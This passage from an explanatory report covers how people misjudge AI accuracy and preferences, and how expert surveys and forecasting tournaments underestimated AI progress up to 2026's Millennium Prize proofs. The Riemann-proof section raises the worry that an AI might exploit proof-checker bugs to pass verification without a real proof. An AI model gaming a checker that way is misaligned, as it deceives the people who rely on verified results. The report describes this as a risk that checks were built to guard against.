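One failure does not prove that 94% was too high. But suppose that this chatbot, like ChatGPT in the mathematics test, is right about 80% of the time however hard people find the question. Suppose also that checking an answer takes one minute and catches every error, and that she loses ten minutes to each error she misses. If she thinks the chatbot is right 84% of the time, she expects to lose 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 minutes per answer by not checking, so she checks. If she thinks it is right 94% of the time, she expects to lose only 0.6 minutes, so she stops checking. Over 100 easy questions, she then loses 200 minutes to 20 errors, when checking every answer would have taken 100.

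The same reasoning can make her too pessimistic. If she had first seen the chatbot fail an easy question, her estimate of its chances on a hard one would have dropped from 35% to 13%, although its real success rate was 80%. She might then have decided not to use it for the work where it could help her most.

Dreyfuss and Raux found both kinds of mistake when people had real choices to make. In one experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a human or an AI and saw each result. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. Participants then decided who should do 20 more problems, ten of each type. The best choice was humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones.

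People who assume that a single ability determines performance on every problem will find it hard to accept that the best split is to use AI for hard problems and humans for easy ones. They expect an AI that beats humans on hard problems to beat them on easy ones too. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% chose the best split. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% chose the best split. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. Using AI for everything also lowers the average score only slightly, from 14.4 correct answers out of 20 with the best split to 13.2, while using only humans gives 10.1.

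Rejecting AI altogether was thus the worse error in that setting, and odd-looking mistakes can push people towards it. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some errors were ones a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy, while others were stranger, more like answering that question with advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger errors, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Yet Dewey was highly accurate overall, and other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless. Only 1.3% of the parents who saw the stranger errors later used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but those figures represent roughly 6 and 15 people.

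### Predicting what a model will choose

Many of the decisions that people might hand to an AI agent have no single right answer and depend on what the user wants, so users need to know how closely the model's choices match their own preferences. Misperceived alignment means misjudging this match. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured this misperception in January 2025 with 300 Americans. Participants first made choices in nine economic games and problems. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for predictions close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

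| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

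In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0, where predictions match people's choices, to 1, where they match the model's, the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. GPT-4o's choices were also odd by human standards, since it was generous with strangers but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected the AI to give away about 3.5 more. To test whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers, the researchers also asked them to predict how the AI would share 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. Generous participants again expected a more generous AI, while their choices in the betting games explained little of this prediction.

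In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. They found a similar amount of self-projection, but it distorted the average prediction much less. When many people each assume that others are somewhat like themselves, their errors largely cancel out and the average is close to the typical human choice. This makes it accurate for a group of people, but not for GPT-4o. The researchers found no evidence that experienced users of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately.

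He and colleagues also show mathematically that people who underestimate a model's bias can be worse off when the model improves. Suppose that a user's own rough guess is typically off by 1 unit and that researching the question properly would take too long. She should delegate to the model only if its error is less than 1. But if she perceives just 15% of its true error, about the middle of the measured range, she will delegate whenever the error is below 6.7. If the model's error falls from 7 to 6, she will therefore start relying on it, even though its error is six times that of her own guess.

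### Longer and more confident answers

People also judge an answer by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer, which chat windows don't normally show.

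The model's probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than participants' estimates did. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people may be less overconfident in ordinary use.

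In a second experiment, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in one that expressed certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Long explanations also raised participants' confidence, but participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw no explanation.

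A chatbot's confident tone is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is right. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a study in which people and four language models estimated their own performance on tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. Both tended to be overconfident, and the chatbots remained so even when they were wrong.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, participants judged the answers more accurately, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, so a warning is more useful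 to someone who can look the answer up.

A human-like manner may also raise trust. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which it made a system seem more accurate. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that people expect objective information more often when they ask an AI a question than when they ask another person the same question. They might therefore mistake a chatbot's reassurance for a factual assessment, even if they would recognise the same reassurance from a friend as kindness.

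### Would better models solve the problem?

The laboratory experiments on beliefs used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so trusting them with easy questions is much less risky. If the chatbot in the worked example were right on 99% of easy questions, the user would be correct to stop checking, since she would lose only 0.1 minutes per question on average.

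Pessimistic estimates can also become less accurate as models improve. The participants who gave ChatGPT a 65% chance of solving the hardest problems in 2023 underestimated it by about 15 points. If they gave the same estimate for a model that solved every problem, they would underestimate it by 35 points. Experience should raise such estimates, but only among people who try hard problems.

How hard people find a problem may also be a better guide to how well some newer models will do on it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday reasoning problems, such as working out where nearby objects are in relation to one another. Across categories of problem, the accuracy of one small model, gemma-4-12b, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 is perfect. ChatGPT's results in the 2023 mathematics test had almost no correlation with human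 difficulty. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't show a trend over time. They do show that human difficulty can predict an AI's performance well in one field and poorly in another, and users can't easily tell which is true of the field they are asking about.

Social scientists who use language models as substitutes for human participants face the same uncertainty. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's well on one task, this can lead researchers to expect a good match on related tasks, as they might with a person. It cites a review of 53 studies that used models this way, and only one of those studies had compared the models' predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

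People would still misjudge chatbots in some ways even if the answers were always correct. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save time on both easy and difficult short tasks. It saved about 26 seconds on the difficult ones but no measurable time on the easy ones, such as naming a few Olympic medallists. Writing a request and reading the reply takes time, however good the reply is. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which has a very similar design, also found that people overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks, and that they used it for those tasks more often than people predicted.

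He and colleagues think that newer models' choices may move closer to what people expect, which would reduce the gap between the average prediction and the model's average choice. They expect self-projection, the assumption that a model shares one's own preferences, to last longer. If a cautious investor and a bold one each believe that the same model shares their taste for risk, at least one of them is wrong, however good the model is. A chatbot with information about its user could adapt its choices to her, but people would probably still project any preferences they had not told it about.

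## How well did AI researchers predict when milestones would come?

AI researchers know far more than most users about how AI systems work, and thousands of them have predicted when these systems would reach particular milestones. The longest record of these forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed published researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept almost all the questions the same, so the answers show how the forecasts changed as well as whether they came true.

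### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, gives response rates of 21% and 17%, with 352 replies in 2016. For the 2023 survey, the group added four more conferences and journals and wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied. The December 2024 survey had more than 1,000 respondents, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

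Most of the people invited didn't reply, which would distort the results if enthusiasts replied more often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. As precautions, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents, and in 2023 looked up details of many people who had not replied, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were somewhat less likely than average to take part, and those who did expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this imbalance alone would have made the forecast dates slightly earlier.

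The questions were about feasibility. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chose to.

### From three numbers to a date

AI Impacts randomly divided respondents into two groups. The first group named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The second group received fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Each respondent therefore gave three pairs of a time t_j and a probability p_j.

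Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, turned each set of three points into a curve F(t), the chance that the milestone has arrived within t years. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and chose the numbers that made this sum as small as possible:

Σ (p_j − F(t_j))²

They then took the average of all n respondents' curves at each point in time:

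F̄(t) = (1/n) · Σ F_i(t)

Newspapers quote the year when this average reaches 50%. It may be that no respondent gave that date, and none saw the curve that the researchers drew on their behalf.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match all three points in a respondent's forecast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when he switched to curves that pass through all three points, the overall dates barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

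The method of combining the curves mattered much more. Suppose that three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2045 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%, so one confident person makes the mean more than three times the median. In the 2023 survey, the mean gave earlier dates than the median for low probabilities and later dates for high ones. When asked whether machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of researchers gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The mean falls between the two clusters, at a probability that almost nobody gave. Adamczewski used the median in his summary, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

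### All tasks or all occupations?

AI Impacts also asked about human-level AI. It asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching the task milestone by 2047 and a 50% chance of them reaching the occupation milestone by 2116.

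Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. Respondents who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them think of obstacles. Some may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

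Whether people named years or gave probabilities also had a large effect. For all tasks, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who named years and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities. The raw answers show the same inconsistency. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years in the first group, but the second group's median probability for 20 years ahead was only 30%.

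Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table compares his result with those from the original method. In his own calculation, the original method gave 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
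| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Readers have mostly seen the first row. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is a selective summary, and it leaves out how much the researchers disagreed. On the combined question, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities for 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

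### Thirteen years earlier in a single year

In 2016, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and about a year later, in autumn 2023, it was 2047. AI Impacts used the same wording in each survey, so wording can't explain the change.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues found that adding four conferences and journals to the survey had no notable effect on opinion, so a different mix of respondents is unlikely to explain the earlier forecasts. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents, who forecast human-level AI in 34 years, expected it sooner than the 2022 respondents had overall.

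For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The expected date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Researchers seem to have revised their general outlook much more than their views of specific tasks, which suggests that the distant dates depended partly on their mood at the time.

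It is too early to judge the 2047 date or the 2023 forecast's 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027. The surveys' forecasts for specific milestones are a better test.

### Was the 2016 group about right?

In 2023, Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey with the help of judges, and compared the results with the median forecasts. Some of the grading was subjective. The table shows a selection.

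| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in the Python programming language | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
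| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

Alexander concluded that the 2016 group had predicted the timing "just right". Six milestones came earlier than the group expected and six later. Only one result, AI's continuing failure at Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals.

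Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, looked at the same surveys and concluded that language models had surprised most experts. They agreed that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, but found that progress had been slower than researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming.

The two readings are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an overall count. A researcher who expected robots to fold laundry in 2021 and language models to write simple programs in 2026 expected the first too early and the second too late, but had no bias on average. The language and programming milestones matter more for judging beliefs about generative AI, and the 2016 group mostly underestimated progress on those.

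Both Alexander and Planned Obsolescence point out that the 2022 group did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the group had forecast and none came later. That count is a little unfair, because he graded the forecasts in 2023 and all of the group's median dates were 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. But eight of the nine came so early that they fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for some things AI had already done, such as winning at poker.

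The researchers were no better at predicting the order in which milestones would come. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suggests that a similar group did so much worse on the same questions six years later because many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, instead of working out a date. He compares this habit to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. If something happens in 2023, people who always say "six years" will be wrong by one year when asked in 2016 and by five years when asked in 2022.

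This explanation can be checked against the forecasts. If researchers had a fixed date in mind, it would have stayed the same between the two surveys, whereas if they thought of a milestone as a fixed number of years away, its date would have become six years later. The median change was three years, so thinking in fixed distances seems to account for about half of what happened, although news about a task could also have moved its date.

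### Forecasts about mathematics

Researchers made some of their largest errors about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem of this kind and when it would prove new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

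| Forecaster | Publishable new theorems | A problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 2066 | – |
| 2022 survey | 2037 | – |
| 2023 survey | 2045 | 2050 |
| December 2024 survey | – | about 2054 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | – | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Todd | – | 7% chance by December 2027 |

The dates in the first two rows are Alexander's medians, while those in the third come from Grace and colleagues' averaged curves, so the apparent shift from 2037 to 2045 may not reflect a real change in forecasts. The 2024 date was exactly 30 years away, which fits Platt's Law.

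In the 2023 survey, researchers expected a Millennium-type problem to take AI longer than any of the other 38 tasks. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years sooner. The math problem is harder for people, since there are many electricians and hardly anyone has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Researchers may have made the same mistake as the participants in the ChatGPT experiments, who assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI.

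A few people expected much faster progress. Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted the advances in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and the proof settles the two that amount to disproving smoothness, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its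 AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages, reaching the solution after about 88 hours. OpenAI then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

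There was a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its attempt only after hearing about their work, and he asked whether it had trained the model on their drafts. OpenAI said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. The answer affects who deserves credit, and perhaps how much the model found without human ideas. It makes little difference to judging the forecasts, because AI contributed heavily to both efforts.

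Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released 377 more mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this would have been huge news if Alpöge had not released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

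In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the pattern of the prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and it is one of the seven Millennium problems. Alpöge found the proof with Claude over months of repeated, expert-guided work. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

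Nobody could read all of that in a day, but computers could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement published on 21 November, certifies the proof on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
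- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that formal statement.
- Several separate programs had checked the logic of the proof.

AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. The last check addressed this worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner built a checker that has its own formal proof of correctness. His checker was one of the programs that accepted the result.

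The December 2024 survey's median prediction was about 28 years too late. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could have done it within a year, so by its own definition the error was slightly larger. For publishable theorems, the 2016 prediction was 40 years too late and the 2022 prediction was 11 years too late, even counting only from autumn 2026.

Todd's 7% gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. The panel's 60% would get 0.16, but the comparison favors the panel because its deadline was 2040, while Todd's was 2027. A forecaster could have given a 60% chance by 2040 and still less than 7% by 2027. Marcus was wrong to call Schmidt's forecast a fantasy, since AI had solved hundreds of open problems within about 15 months.

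Of the two Millennium solutions, Navier–Stokes is the clearer case of AI solving a problem by itself, because the agents did the work in a few days. The Riemann proof depended much more on a human expert. Both would count toward a forecast that AI would "help" solve such a problem, but perhaps only Navier–Stokes would count toward a forecast that AI would solve one alone.

Todd says he was wrong because he did not expect models to master difficult problems with known answers so quickly, and because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving those and having new ideas. Even people with access to the strongest models underestimated them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the September attempt on the six open problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

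## How well did forecasting tournaments and expert panels do?

AI Impacts paid researchers to answer its surveys regardless of their accuracy, while forecasting tournaments pay for accurate predictions. They also attract superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitics. Many earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored in the early 2010s. If proven skill and good incentives were enough to predict AI progress, these people should have predicted it.

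### How a tournament scores a probability

A tournament needs a scoring rule that makes it worthwhile for people to report what they really believe. The Brier score does this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on her belief, so she can't change it by exaggerating or hedging. The term (p − q)² is zero when she reports what she believes and grows as her forecast moves away from that belief in either direction. Lower scores are better, so her best strategy is to report what she believes. Statisticians call such a rule "proper".

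In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. The Brier score for that forecast is

(1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

which is almost the worst possible. A group of experts gave 8.6%, which scores 0.84. If AI had fallen short, the two forecasts would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, and hardly anyone would have noticed the difference. Because a single score is little evidence of skill, tournaments average the scores over many questions.

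### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them, first within their own group and later in mixed groups of superforecasters and experts, revising their numbers as they went. Many of the questions were about the distant future, and forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the winner, so the institute also rewarded participants for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

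Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
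| Score on MMLU, the set of examination questions | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. The four mistakes are related, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. But the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did, despite their record in geopolitics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill at forecasting in one field does not necessarily carry over to another.

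The superforecasters had some warning. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts for MATH and other benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its forecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH by mid-2022. The best score by then was 50%, after Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% in a single step. One participant in the existential risk tournament cited this result as a reason not to underestimate future progress.

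*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) shows how much that step mattered. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, but not by enough. The best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Experts were less surprised, although Steinhardt points out that they may have heard about Minerva before the first deadline. One participant commented on the article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did.

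Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

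Participants underestimated progress in AI but greatly overestimated it in clean energy. For example, hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. So although the tournament is good evidence that people underestimated AI, it does little to show that experts are better forecasters in general.

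The institute also gave the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. The result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how much worse the public was on AI. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

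*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's experts were more worried than its superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. In the first results, however, participants who had been more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the rest.

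### Who sits on the expert panel?

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it asks roughly the same people new questions about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 12 had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

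The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

People with strong views about AI might be more willing to join such a panel. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those the institute had invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, but this hardly changed the results. They also found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

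For questions with a numerical answer, panellists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. A common way to score a percentile forecast x against a result y, with τ as the percentile written as a fraction, is

τ · (y − x) if the result is higher, or (1 − τ) · (x − y) if it is lower

Suppose someone gives 60% as the 75th percentile for a benchmark score. If the result is 94%, the penalty is 0.75 × 34 = 25.5, but if it is 26%, equally far away, the penalty is only 0.25 × 34 = 8.5. Because the penalty is three times as large for a 75th percentile that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, people do best by choosing the number they think the result has a one-in-four chance of exceeding.

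### The panel's forecasts against the results

One of the panel's first questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, most of which would take an expert hours or days. In April 2025 the best public result was 19%.

| Question | When the panel answered | Experts' median | Public's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | summer 2025 | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
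| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | – | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | – | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

AI passed the experts' median 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than four years early. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

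FrontierMath scores warrant caution because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, developed it with funding from OpenAI, and OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. But a leak could hardly explain the whole rise, because in the same month OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had no known solution to leak.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the experts' median forecast for 2030. Todd puts the best result by the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

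A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some model could solve. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Such a small sample makes the benchmark a poor measure of how fast models improved, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts. Panellists were asked for the best score that any model would achieve, and they should have allowed for the luck that usually contributes to the highest score when many models take a short test.

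The public generally expected slower progress than the experts did, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal. On questions about AI's capabilities and effects, a randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. The public sample consisted largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weighted their answers to match the US population, but people with less interest in forecasting might have done worse.

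### A vote share is not a probability

Some of the panel's questions were less clear than those on benchmarks. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. But they had actually asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. One expert might be 99% sure, and another 51% sure, that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid". Both should answer 30%, and you can't tell from either answer how likely that expert thinks rapid progress is.

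The Forecasting Research Institute asked about votes because no official source will ever declare that progress was "rapid", whereas the institute can count its own panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them. After criticism from readers, including a detailed analysis by the blogger titotal, the institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake did not affect the benchmark forecasts, because those questions asked about scores directly.

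Readers also objected that the scenarios left out people who expected less progress than the slow one described. Even in that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The institute thought these people could still choose "slow" as the best match. The objection was reasonable in November 2025, but the slow scenario's software forecast soon looked modest. By May 2026, the best models had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people close to 16 hours, the longest METR could measure.

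In February 2026 the institute reported when its panellists expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointing out that many of those who gave early dates had also argued that beating the benchmark would mean little.

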